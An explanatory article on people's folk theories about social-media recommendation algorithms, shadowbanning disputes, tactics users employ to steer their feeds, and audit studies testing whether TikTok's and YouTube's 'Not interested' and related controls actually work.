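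Some of the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos were generic and always appeared, such as "This video is popular in your country". Many of the personal reasons did not fit the account's behaviour. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything.

The researchers caught this only because they controlled the account. A real user who comments now and then would probably believe the explanation and take it as TikTok's confirmation that comments steer the feed. The label is poor evidence that comments affect TikTok's ranking, though they may still do so. TikTok may also have improved the labels since. Researchers have begun only more recently to study how people interpret such labels in daily use. Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American adults for *Exploring social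 media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* because researchers knew so little about which labels users see.

Companies also tell users that what they have noticed is not happening. The longest-running dispute is over shadowbanning, in which a platform reduces the reach of someone's posts without saying so. Instagram's head said shadowbanning "is not a thing". For *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and read posts, blogs and videos about the dispute. She calls the companies' conduct "black box gaslighting". Because people assume that a platform knows its own algorithm best, the platform can make them doubt what they know and can discredit their criticism.

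Users and platforms disagree about shadowbanning partly because they define it differently. According to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning*, platforms usually deny the practice by relying on what the term meant in 2001, when forum moderators hid a person's posts from everyone else. They attribute individual complaints to glitches, dull content or chance. Yet most will admit to reducing the visibility of some posts, which is what users today generally mean by the term. Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022) documents how platforms train software to identify posts that are misleading, risky or offensive, but not bad enough to remove, and then rank them lower. Users find this hard to detect.

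The influencers were right that such a practice exists, and a denial can be literally true and still mislead them. But that doesn't mean any particular creator whose views are falling has been subjected to it.

The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* reports on a study of marginalised users who believed that platforms had shadowbanned them. The researchers recommended that companies explain which kinds of content they suppress and validate users' experiences "instead of denying that they suppress content". Explaining seems better than validating, because agreeing with everyone who complains would confirm false suspicions along with true ones. A record for each account, like the file of labels that X now lets regular posters download, gives people something to check.

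### Revising a belief when the platform changes

DeVito and colleagues judged that 17 of their 28 participants held malleable theories and eight held rigid ones. They could not classify the other three. One person asserted a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer pressed. Another, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed works, tripled the number of factors in their theory after seeing the extra cards. By contrast, one participant rejected every new card and trusted only personal observation.

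The method probably makes people look more flexible than they are. When a researcher hands someone a card and says that people often mention this factor, that person has some reason to find a place for it. The rigid group is harder to explain as a result of the method. It is also more worrying, because its members tended to rely on what they saw on the platform, which is the kind of evidence that coincidence distorts most.

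DeVito's 2021 study tracked how users' beliefs changed over a longer period. For seven weeks in the summer of 2019, 25 LGBTQ+ users, none of them professional influencers, completed weekly tasks such as drawing how a post reaches its audience and listing every change they could remember. Each then gave a long interview. DeVito chose this group because they can suffer real harm when a post is shown to the wrong relative, so they have strong reasons to watch the feed closely. She sorted their thinking into four levels of complexity.

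| Level | What the person believes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic awareness | Some automatic system is at work | One participant's drawing labelled it "internet magic" |
| Causal powers | It has a specific effect | It picks which posts friends see |
| Mechanistic fragments | Several known factors go into the decision | Likes, posting time and closeness all count |
| Mechanistic ordering | The factors combine in a known order or ranking | It keeps close friends' posts, then ranks them mainly by past comments |

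The levels measure how detailed a theory is, not whether it is true. The vague theory that "it picks which posts friends see" is correct, but a detailed flowchart of Facebook's ranking could be wrong at every step.

The complexity of people's theories did affect how they coped with change. DeVito calls people at the upper two levels of complexity structural theorists and those at the lower two functional theorists. When something changed, functional theorists mostly watched and waited, or tried a few things for an hour or so, and then adjusted their privacy settings or the kind of post they made. Structural theorists gathered more information, experimented more and tailored their response to how they thought the ranking now worked. They were also satisfied with the outcome more often, although in most cases nobody could verify that their tactics had caused it.

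Even noticing a change is difficult. All but three of DeVito's participants described at least one change in how a platform automatically selects or distributes posts, but they were about twice as likely to do so without mentioning an algorithm as to mention one. One who did mention an algorithm wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" The user has no good way to tell which of these explains the drop in comments. DeVito counted a change whenever a participant perceived one, whether or not the company had altered anything, so the study doesn't show how often people detect real changes or imagine them.

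Whether people bother to work out a new theory depends partly on what they think the platform is for. DeVito calls this perceived platform spirit, meaning the user's understanding of the platform's stated mission, its record and what it lets people do. Participants saw adapting as work, and they generally did it when a change respected that spirit. When a change violated it, most left, or cut back if they could not realistically leave.

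One participant saw Tumblr as a place for sexual self-expression and left after it banned nudity. The same person thought Facebook had lost touch with its mission of connecting people, but stayed because too many contacts were there, and posted less. A few structural theorists who were strongly attached to a platform instead used their beliefs about its algorithm to counteract it, for instance by liking old posts from friends whom Facebook had apparently stopped showing them.

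Platform spirit explains why two people with the same theory respond so differently to the same update, which a purely technical account would miss. It is less convincing as a way to predict those responses. People described a platform's spirit and their reasons for leaving in the same study, often after they had left, and people who have left are likely to remember feeling betrayed.

### Whether users' theories count as knowledge

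A theory does not have to be accurate to be useful. In a 1986 study of home thermostats, described in Quartz, Willett Kempton found that some people thought of the thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is close to the truth. Others thought of it as a tap that releases more heat the further it is turned, yet they sometimes used less energy. In a study by DeVito and colleagues, a student from India decided that hashtags were the main factor in how widely Instagram distributed posts. The student began using them and reached more friends back home. The researchers call such a theory "good enough" for its owner's purposes.

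Cotter argues that users' understandings have value as knowledge and that the company's own account is partial. An engineer may know every weight in the ranking formula without knowing what it is like to post as a member of a group the formula treats badly. DeVito, drawing on feminist standpoint theory, similarly argues that people on the margins are well placed to notice faults in a system that works smoothly for everyone else.

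Researchers can sometimes check what such users report. TikTok users have long complained of "reaching the wrong audience", when the app seems to show a post only to hostile viewers and abusive comments flood in. Doyle's *A Quantitative Investigation of “Reaching the Wrong Audience” on TikTok* tested this specific complaint on 1,455 posts and about 454,500 comments, using software that rates the sentiment of text, and reports a partial verification. The cause can only be inferred, because comments don't reveal who TikTok showed a post to.

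A belief can become common without becoming better supported. Several of Felaco's participants thought that people listen to them through their phones' microphones and use what they hear to choose videos. Believers can cite a video that followed a conversation, but they don't count the conversations that no video followed. Each new story looks like independent support for the theory, even though the believers have all made the same mistake.

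Shared beliefs can also protect a platform from criticism. Felaco told 50 participants about Andrea, who makes good LGBTQ+ videos that follow TikTok's rules but still get few views. Many blamed Andrea and suggested better communication, lighter material or a joke. Only a small minority thought an algorithm might be holding the videos back. Blaming the creator was more common in this group than suspecting shadowbanning, but that doesn't make it the more credible explanation.

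Users' testimony is more reliable about what happened to them than about why it happened. If a hundred creators report that their views collapsed in the same week, they have established something the company should have to explain, even if they are all wrong about the cause.

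## What people do to change their feed

Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, many of whom worried that apps listen to their conversations. One talked loudly about certain topics so that the app would overhear and recommend them, which could work only if the app was listening.

More ordinary tactics depend on beliefs in the same way. They fall into five groups, according to how people expect them to work.

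| Approach | What people do | What has to be true for it to work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed the system | Like, search for, rewatch or linger on what they want more of | The system counts the action as interest and correctly guesses what the interest is |
| Starve it | Swipe away fast, leave posts unopened, withhold likes from things they enjoy | The system learns something from a brief or missing response |
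| Correct it | Press "Not interested", block accounts, filter keywords, report posts | The control affects the ranking, and its effect extends to similar items |
| Separate activities | Use a second account or private browsing | The company keeps separate profiles and does not link them |
| Reset or leave | Swamp the old history, turn off personalisation, stay away for a while | Old behaviour counts for less once the user buries it or stops adding to it |

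Most of the detail comes from three small interview studies. Li and colleagues spoke mainly to people aged 18 to 25 who used Chinese platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. Vera and Ghosh interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they wanted to stop seeing for *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025). *Taming TikTok* (Dai, Hajiyeva and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of ten BIPOC users (Black, Indigenous and people of colour) aged 19 to 27, of whom six were Latino, two Black and two Asian.

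| Participants who reported the tactic | Li and colleagues (34 people) | Vera and Ghosh (14 people) | Dai and colleagues (10 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipping or ignoring unwanted items | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | 21 | 2 | 7 |
| Searching for something they want | 19 | not counted separately | 6 |
| Blocking an account | 2 | 2 | not counted |
| Leaving the app, even briefly | 12 | 1 | not counted |

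These numbers do not measure how common a tactic is among users in general, and the studies count tactics differently. For example, the nine people Dai and colleagues counted as skipping include some who pressed "Not interested". Only two of Vera and Ghosh's participants had used that button, and both said it was hard to find, which may partly explain the low number. Skipping is common in all three studies, probably because it takes no extra effort. People swipe away from videos they dislike whether or not they are trying to change their feed.

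### Feeding and starving

Users sometimes swipe to send the system a message, but the system treats these swipes as ordinary behaviour, the same as swipes made out of boredom. Li and colleagues call such actions "intentional implicit feedback".

Searching is a popular way to bring new topics into a feed. Several of Li and colleagues' participants searched for unfamiliar topics to escape a repetitive feed, and one thought that each search updates a profile the platform keeps. But people cannot choose how a search affects what they are shown. A woman who looked up exam centres began to see posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which she did not believe in and which made her anxious.

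Participants disagreed about how much a search counts. One person in Vera and Ghosh's study said that a single search shaped their feed for five weeks. Another had lent his phone to a friend who looked up a health problem, and videos tagged #antibiotics had appeared ever since. But a fan of the anime series "Haikyuu!!" in Li and colleagues' study kept getting posts about it after she had moved on to another anime and searched for that instead. Both experiences could be accurate, because one search may have a large effect when the system has no earlier data on the user's interest in a topic, and very little when the user has spent months clicking on something else.

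Users who try to starve the system rely on a more doubtful belief, that it registers when they do nothing. Li and colleagues point out that recommender systems have typically treated implicit signals as positive, so a click counts as interest but a missing click may count for nothing. The app's layout also affects what the system can register. Douyin plays one video at a time, so a fast swipe leaves a record of a very short watch. Xiaohongshu shows a page of posts to choose from, and a user who deliberately ignores a post does the same thing as a user who never noticed it.

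Some participants thought carefully about when to ignore unwanted posts and when to press "Not interested". One assumed that posts about the film "The Wandering Earth" had appeared because the film was popular and the system was testing her interest. She ignored them, expecting them to disappear, and saved the button for things she "deeply detested". Another participant avoided the button because she feared that if enough users pressed it, the post might not reach people who needed it. She was right that one person's behaviour can affect another's feed, since companies retrain their models on everyone's data, but a single press can have little effect.

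### Correcting

When people want to remove something from their feed, they usually use explicit controls such as "Not interested", blocking and reporting. Li and colleagues counted how often participants mentioned a tactic together with a purpose. Explicit controls made up 10 of the 12 mentions for reducing inappropriate content, while indirect tactics, mostly searching, made up 24 of the 29 for increasing variety. This makes sense because most explicit controls only let people object to something, and someone who is bored may not know what to ask for instead.

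A correction also has to cover the right range of items. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants, tired of wedding videos, added words including "marriage", "engaged", "bride" and "bridesmaids" to TikTok's keyword filter. The filter removed videos with those words, but wedding videos with other hashtags still came through. Blocking accounts was also too narrow for one woman, who found that every unwanted video came from a different creator. Another participant reported bigoted posts, believing this would train the algorithm as well as alert the moderators. That belief is reasonable because X's ranking formula includes a large penalty for posts a user is likely to report, but TikTok may not work the same way.

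Vera and Ghosh use the term "algorithmic persistence" for unwanted videos that keep coming despite a user's best efforts. Their evidence shows that people have this experience, but not how often. The recruitment survey asked what types of content people consistently tried to avoid, so someone who had got rid of a topic with one swipe had little reason to take part. The researchers say that 14 interviews cannot establish the phenomenon, and suggest testing it with automated accounts. Kaplan and colleagues found that "Not interested" does have an effect on TikTok, which suggests that some of these users had more influence than they could see.

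### Separating, resetting and leaving

Some people try to keep certain activity from affecting their recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked several hundred people whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). Some respondents used private browsing for this purpose. One had many YouTube accounts so that links from a friend would not influence the main one. Another tried to stop friends with different musical tastes from searching on the respondent's phone.

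Other people act on the belief that companies combine data from different platforms. Three of Dai and colleagues' ten participants tried to influence TikTok through other platforms, and one said that Googling something eventually changes the ads on TikTok. If companies do combine data this way, a second account may hide less than its owner thinks. But the Google example is about ads, and a company can use outside data to choose ads without using it to choose videos.

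People who say they "reset" their feed are often only changing their behaviour for a short time. One of Cen and colleagues' respondents played music they didn't like to throw the algorithm off. A participant in the BIPOC study tried to refresh the feed by scrolling past one video after another without engaging with any of them.

Three participants in Li and colleagues' study turned off personalisation on Xiaohongshu, either for privacy or to avoid becoming addicted. All three turned it back on because the feed had become dull. One said he had used the app much less while personalisation was off.

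Twelve of the 34 interviewees had stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. One wanted to let the recommender "cool down". Another watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and found his feed full of AI. He stayed away for a time and saw fewer AI videos when he came back. His absence may have helped, but the interviews took place in the months after ChatGPT's release, when AI videos may have come and gone in many people's feeds anyway.

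### An experiment with a music player

In interviews, people describe their own behaviour, and someone who claims to use likes strategically may simply like a lot of songs. To observe behaviour directly, Cen and colleagues built a music player, gave people different information about its algorithm and recorded what they clicked.

The test distinguishes naive listeners from strategic ones. A naive listener responds to each song on its merits, regardless of how the algorithm works or whether recommendations will follow. A strategic listener takes both into account. If researchers change just what people believe about the algorithm, or just whether they expect recommendations from it, only strategic listeners should behave differently.

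The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. They excluded 28 people who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual. About 70% of the final sample used Spotify or another music recommender at least a few times a week. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions with popular songs from 16 genres. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it.

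In the first random assignment, the researchers gave half of the participants a personal stake by telling them that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like.

The second assignment, made after the warm-up session, determined what participants were told about the algorithm. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A third group received no such information and was told to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

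The player in these sessions actually picked songs at random for everyone, without an algorithm. On a real platform, a person who likes more songs soon hears different songs, so researchers cannot easily tell whether the person's later behaviour is a tactic or a response to the new music. Here, the only systematic difference between the groups was what they had read.

| Comparison, average per person in the second session | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
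| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told that likes count more, compared with no information | 2.9 more | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Told that listening time counts more, compared with no information | 3.0 fewer | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Expecting personal recommendations, compared with not expecting them | 3.6 more | 3.0 more | 6.9 more |

People who read that likes count more rated an average of 11.7 songs, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by people who read that listening time counts more. A small change in the instructions produced this difference. The effect on listening time was less clear. People who read that listening time counts more seemed to vary their listening more from song to song, as they would if they were staying longer with songs they wanted to hear again. But this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers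 corrected for the number of comparisons.

This is evidence of changed behaviour because the results come from recorded clicks, not from people's memories or interpretations of their own actions. Participants were also randomly assigned their instructions, so the groups' tastes should have been similar, and differences in taste are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

Cen and colleagues argue that their results cannot be mainly due to participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. This sometimes happens in experiments, and telling people that likes matter sounds rather like asking for likes. But the group told about listening time used likes less, although their instructions did not mention likes. The prospect of personal recommendations also changed several kinds of behaviour. In addition, each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, which made it hard to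 guess what the researchers were comparing.

The results don't fit the strategic account perfectly. If people were acting strategically, those with a personal stake should have responded more to information about the algorithm than the others did, but the study found no strong evidence of this. Participants with nothing to gain may have adapted out of habit, or to give the researchers useful data. Some of the extra clicks were also on buttons such as "pause", perhaps just because people pay more attention to a task that will produce something for them.

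Someone who skips quickly hears more songs in five minutes and so has more chances to like one. To account for this, the researchers also looked at the share of songs that people rated, rather than the number, and their interpretation did not change.

Participants above and below 35 both rated more songs when they expected recommendations, but the younger group also skipped much more. The increase in ratings was 4.7 songs among frequent users of music services and 1.5 among infrequent users. This is consistent with people putting in more effort when they value the recommendations more, although frequent users may simply be keener on music.

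The experiment measures average differences, so it cannot show how many individuals acted strategically. It also cannot show whether their efforts would have gotten them better songs. The researchers told participants what the algorithm was tracking, which people on a real platform have to work out for themselves.

In a survey afterwards, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions. The often-quoted figure that 47% act strategically on real platforms is much less reliable. It comes from the open question about "talking" to an algorithm or "hiding" things from it, which gave examples of both and may have encouraged people to say yes. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and 47% is the average. The standard deviation between these ChatGPT sessions was 19 percentage points, so the result varied widely from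 one to the next.

No later study appears to have repeated the behavioural test. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites the test, but surveys people about their own strategic behaviour and compares their answers with those of "digital twins", AI models set up to answer as those people would. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) includes a survey on whether people have ever deliberately interacted with an item to see more of it, or avoided it to see less. These surveys can show how widely people report strategic behaviour, but they rely on people's own accounts.

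### What steering costs

Steering a feed often means giving up something enjoyable now for a better feed later. One of Cen and colleagues' respondents sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar ones. Another gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they liked the band and punk music in general. In the experiment, people who expected recommendations spent less time on each song and skipped more, which the researchers interpret as sorting through music quickly to give the algorithm more information. This is only a rough measure of the trade-off, because it isn't known whether they enjoyed the session less.

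Changing a feed is also repetitive work. Two of Li and colleagues' participants said they had to press "Not interested" several times before they saw noticeably fewer similar posts. One had watched a long video to the end and then had to mark several related posts to undo the effect. Another of Vera and Ghosh's participants tracked when they had followed particular creators and whether their feed changed afterwards.

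People can use ordinary social gestures, such as following or blocking someone, to steer what an algorithm shows them. A woman in Li and colleagues' study followed 6,000 accounts, which she compared to seeds. She did not care to remember their names as long as they produced good posts. In Vera and Ghosh's study, a man wanted to block creators whose videos annoyed him, but his wife, who shared the account and made videos herself, asked him not to because she felt the creators were not at fault.

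The most lasting burden of steering a feed may be having to monitor one's own behavior. For *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm*, Simpson, Hamann and Semaan (2022) interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users about "domestication", the process of fitting a new technology into one's routines until it feels like one's own. Participants enjoyed TikTok but never felt they had fully tamed it. They feared that one stray click, or watching the wrong video for too long, would change their feed significantly, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into ‘dual experience’ of LGBTQ users on TikTok*. Simpson said people had to be "constantly vigilant" and could never stop thinking about the algorithm.

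The fear may have been exaggerated, since TikTok's feed changes from day to day anyway. But worrying about a single click takes just as much attention even if the click does very little.

Badly chosen videos could hurt these users as well as bore them. An Indigenous participant liked seeing people from tribal communities, but following such content also brought her videos of people appropriating her culture. A Black college student reached "gay TikTok" and found it almost entirely white. Simpson and Semaan (2021), in *For You, or For"You"?*, also interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users and reported that the feed could both affirm and violate a person's identity. The two papers may draw on the same interviews, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

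In the BIPOC pilot, six of the ten participants had encountered discriminatory or stereotypical videos. Dai and colleagues describe the participants' tactics as reactive rather than empowered, which seems right, because someone who presses "Not interested" on a racist video has already seen it and may see several more before the system responds.

Marginalised users, and people who find a topic distressing, therefore probably bear most of the burden of steering, because they have more reason to intervene and more to lose when a tactic fails. But this is an inference from what participants described, since none of these studies compared these groups with other users. Cen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this either, because its participants were choosing among random pop songs and had very little at stake.

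Some people give up trying to change their feed. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants could not get rid of #thatgirl videos, in which young women get up at 5 a.m., drink green juice and work out before a day of study or office work. She eventually deleted her TikTok account.

### How creators' tactics differ

People who post videos also study the algorithm, but they do it to appear in other people's feeds. They choose hashtags and titles to reach more viewers, and some use "algospeak", misspelling or replacing words to get past moderation. They get clearer feedback than viewers do, because they can see a view count after every post, while someone trying to avoid wedding videos can only wait to see whether another one turns up. One participant in Li and colleagues' study said her view counts sometimes made her anxious.

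For creators from marginalised groups, reaching more people isn't always better. In a 2022 study of transfeminine TikTok creators, DeVito calls their situation an "algorithmic trap of visibility". As Vera and Ghosh summarise it, the study describes five folk theories, including that TikTok groups users in ways that help communities form, and that it reduces people to a few attributes that others find acceptable. A creator who believes both has good reason to want visibility on TikTok and to be wary of it.

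The roles of viewer and creator sometimes overlap. One of Li and colleagues' participants noticed that certain tags brought her own posts more views, then searched for those tags to improve what she saw. Some viewers also act on behalf of creators. Karizat and colleagues' participants followed accounts and shared videos partly to get marginalised creators into other people's feeds. The recommender may treat such a share as a sign of the viewer's own taste, so supporting a creator can also change the supporter's feed.

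## Whether the platforms' feedback buttons work

A sock-puppet audit can estimate how pressing "Not interested" changes an account's feed. Researchers give two accounts the same history, press the button on only one, and count how often the unwanted topic appears in each feed. Because the accounts run at the same time, a sudden rise in the topic's popularity should affect both equally.

Two accounts are too few in practice, because feeds drift apart by chance. Audits also take a lot of work. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits on TikTok, and still could not be sure that the recommender had counted their accounts' likes and follows. Scripted accounts also differ from ordinary users, because they simulate a single interest and can press a button indefinitely.

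In a data-donation study, people hand over records of their own viewing, so researchers observe real behaviour but don't control it. The Washington Post analysed TikTok histories donated by nearly 900 American users and found that mental health videos were harder to get out of a feed than many other videos (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). One woman scrolled past them and avoided engaging, but this didn't seem to help.

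The donated records cannot show whether "Not interested" would have helped her, because TikTok's export leaves out presses of the button, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). Including them would not settle the question, because people whose feeds are hardest to change have the most reason to press the button. Comparing them with everyone else could make a working button look useless.

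### "Not interested" against swiping on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues found a way to give many accounts the same viewing history. The TikTok app sends the company's servers reports of which videos an account has watched. The researchers recorded one account's reports, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. This gave the new account a viewing history even though it had never played a video.

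Before using these clones, they checked whether the clones' feeds resembled the original account's. They trained an account on cooking videos, cloned it four times, and requested the next 200 videos for each account without sending any sign of having watched or skipped them. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's, and considerably more than those of three accounts with no history.

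The experiment, run in March and April 2025, covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. It had three phases, each 200 videos long:

1. One account per topic searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its main feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. The researchers made four clones of that account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
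3. One clone from each pair carried on as before. The other went back to watching every video on the topic.

TikTok quickly adapted to the accounts' interests. In the first phase, cooking videos made up 44.5% of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, compared with 1.5% each for accounts that skipped everything.

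The effect of the "Not interested" button was clearest in a smaller trial on cooking videos. Cloned accounts that kept watching cooking videos got about 61 among their next 200 videos. Those that skipped everything got 32, and those that pressed "Not interested" got nine or ten, which was statistically indistinguishable from a feed with no personalisation. Reaching that level took about ten presses per account, one for each cooking video.

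The researchers then ran the second and third phases five times for each topic, with new clones each time.

| Topic | Runs in which "Not interested" cut the topic more than swiping | Runs in which the topic came back after swiping | Runs in which it came back after "Not interested" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

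In the five runs where the button did not do better, the two methods did about equally well.

The design probably understates how well both methods work. The swiping clones skipped everything, so skipping a cooking video looked no different from skipping a video about cats. A real user who watches some videos and skips others gives the system a contrast to learn from. The other clones watched each unwanted video before objecting to it, which signaled interest. Most people would presumably press the button sooner. ChatGPT, which the researchers used to identify topics from the text attached to each video, also missed about a fifth of cooking videos, so the clones didn't object to some of them.

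The counts in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. All five runs for a topic began with clones of a single account, so the study covers three viewing histories rather than 15. The statistical test also treated each video as an independent draw, which overstates certainty when videos on the same topic appear close together. Still, swiping did not do better than the button in any run, and the cooking trial showed a large difference. For a user who wants less of a topic on TikTok, the button is the better choice. It is in the "Share" menu and also appears after a long press on the video.

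### When accounts went back to watching

Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the clone that returned to watching a topic got significantly more of it than the clone that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of the 15 runs after swiping and in 5 of the 15 after "Not interested".

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* describes unwanted topics reappearing within minutes after users stop pressing the button. But when the accounts in the study stopped pressing it, they also watched every video on the topic that came up. No account stopped pressing the button and simply swiped past the topic, so the study cannot show what would happen to a user who did that.

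This makes the result less damning than it sounds. If someone who once rejected cooking videos starts watching them to the end, many people would expect the feed to offer more. But offering more is a serious problem when a person who is trying to give up gambling watches a few betting videos in a weak moment.

Sports betting came back least often, perhaps because betting videos are rare. An account that gets almost none has little chance to revive the interest by watching them, while cooking videos are common enough to keep appearing. The same effect may explain some of the button's advantage. Pressing it leaves fewer videos on the topic than swiping does, so the lower number of relapses doesn't prove that TikTok gives a press more lasting weight than a swipe.

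The study also does not show how long the effect of an objection lasts. Every run completed its second and third phases on the same day, and 200 videos is fewer than users in Masood and colleagues' study saw on an average day. The researchers point out that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still fall short of what users expect.

### Two verdicts on YouTube

Two earlier studies of YouTube disagreed about its "Not interested" button. In *Does this button work?* (2022), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that none of YouTube's controls was really effective and ranked "Not interested" as the least effective. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that the button was the most effective of the methods it tried.

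Mozilla ran a randomised experiment with 22,722 people who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group, which determined which of four messages the button sent to YouTube, or, in the control group, that it sent nothing. Research assistants then judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, each containing a video someone had rejected and one YouTube later recommended to that person. Mozilla counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar.

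Liu and colleagues used 140 scripted accounts, of which 139 completed their runs in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos from channels on one topic: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then used one method 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the home page and beside a video before and after these attempts.

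They also surveyed American adults about the same controls, and 274 respondents passed the attention checks. The table's last two columns give the survey results, adjusted to match the ages and genders of American YouTube users.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) | Adults who knew of the control | Users' rating, from 1 to 5 |
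| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked | 94% | 2.5 |

The two columns of effects are based on different comparisons. Mozilla compared people who sent feedback with people who only thought they had. Liu and colleagues compared each account's recommendations before and after it began objecting. In their control accounts, which only refreshed the page, the topic's share of recommendations rose by an average of 32%, so the before-and-after figures may understate the buttons' effect. But each result for one button and one topic is based on five accounts with ten recommendations each. For example, "Not interested" reduced alt-right videos from nine in 50 to none.

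The scripted accounts also gave negative feedback far more persistently than Mozilla's participants, repeating one action 40 times within a few hours against an interest that was only hours old. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, only 6,147 participants rejected any videos, and they averaged about five each over up to seven months. Many of them probably had years of viewing history for those few rejections to outweigh.

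Real users also do other things between objecting to a video and seeing their next recommendations. They may watch a similar video, which would weaken the objection's effect, or use YouTube's own buttons. If people in Mozilla's control group used those buttons, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

The results also depend on what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues labelled whole channels by topic, while Mozilla judged how similar two particular videos were. In one of Mozilla's examples, someone rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson on Justin Trudeau and later got another Carlson clip, about transgender people. Mozilla counted this as a bad recommendation, and it may well have been, but the person could have objected only to the first clip's subject.

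The studies may rank the buttons differently partly because they use different measures. In the scripted audit, "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly all the videos from the channels it blocked, but videos on the same topic from other channels took their place. Blocking the original channel counts for more under a measure of similarity. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the button also came out ahead when Mozilla looked only at videos from other channels.

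Both studies found the controls less effective in the sidebar beside a video than on the home page. Mozilla found a somewhat smaller effect there. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect, but their accounts always opened a video on the unwanted topic before recording the sidebar. YouTube's recommendations beside an antitheist video may depend more on that video than on any button the viewer has pressed, so the buttons may not clear the sidebar for someone who keeps opening such videos.

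In Mozilla's sample, 39% of the control group's video pairs counted as bad recommendations, compared with 22% in the "Don't recommend channel" group. Tubefilter (2022) misreported the 39% and 22% as shares of participants. The sample also wasn't representative, because Mozilla chose it to include many pairs that were likely to be similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates the rate across all of the control group's pairs at only about 2.3%. If the best button cut that by 43%, the rate would fall to about 1.3%.

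A low rate of unwanted recommendations can still be upsetting if the remaining videos show war or gruesome injuries, and they can add up over months of viewing. One participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with nearly the same title format, including the one they had removed.

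Together, the studies suggest that pressing "Not interested" persistently could clear most of a topic from YouTube's home page in 2022, while pressing it occasionally, as most people do, did little. Neither result is recent, and YouTube may have changed the buttons since.

### Awareness and use

Some people can't benefit from the feedback buttons because they don't know about them. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 44% of adults did not know about "Not interested", while nearly everyone knew about "Dislike", one of the weakest controls in both studies. Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them.

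Users' ratings of the four buttons follow Mozilla's ranking more closely than the ranking from the scripted accounts. This may be because survey respondents pressed buttons about as often as Mozilla's participants did. It is also easier to check whether blocking a channel worked, since the user only has to notice whether the channel comes back. In Mozilla's experiment, blocking reduced but did not eliminate recommendations from the rejected channel, which supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group that had asked YouTube not to recommend it. Some of those people may have watched the channel again, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

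*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on unwanted recommendations, used records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou and found that about 29% of a sample of 27,000 users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once in a month.

People also gave more feedback when it took fewer clicks. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks, while the button in Mozilla's extension took one. People with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those without it. A few very active users made that difference too noisy to be statistically significant, but a difference remained when Mozilla left them out, at 50 compared with 23. The button did not reduce the number of videos people watched.

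### What a reset leaves in place

TikTok offers a "refresh" option for users who want to start over because their feed has gone badly wrong, but it deletes none of their data from the company's servers, according to Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies algorithms. Romano told Mozilla that after a refresh, TikTok shows new topics for a while and then returns to the old ones.

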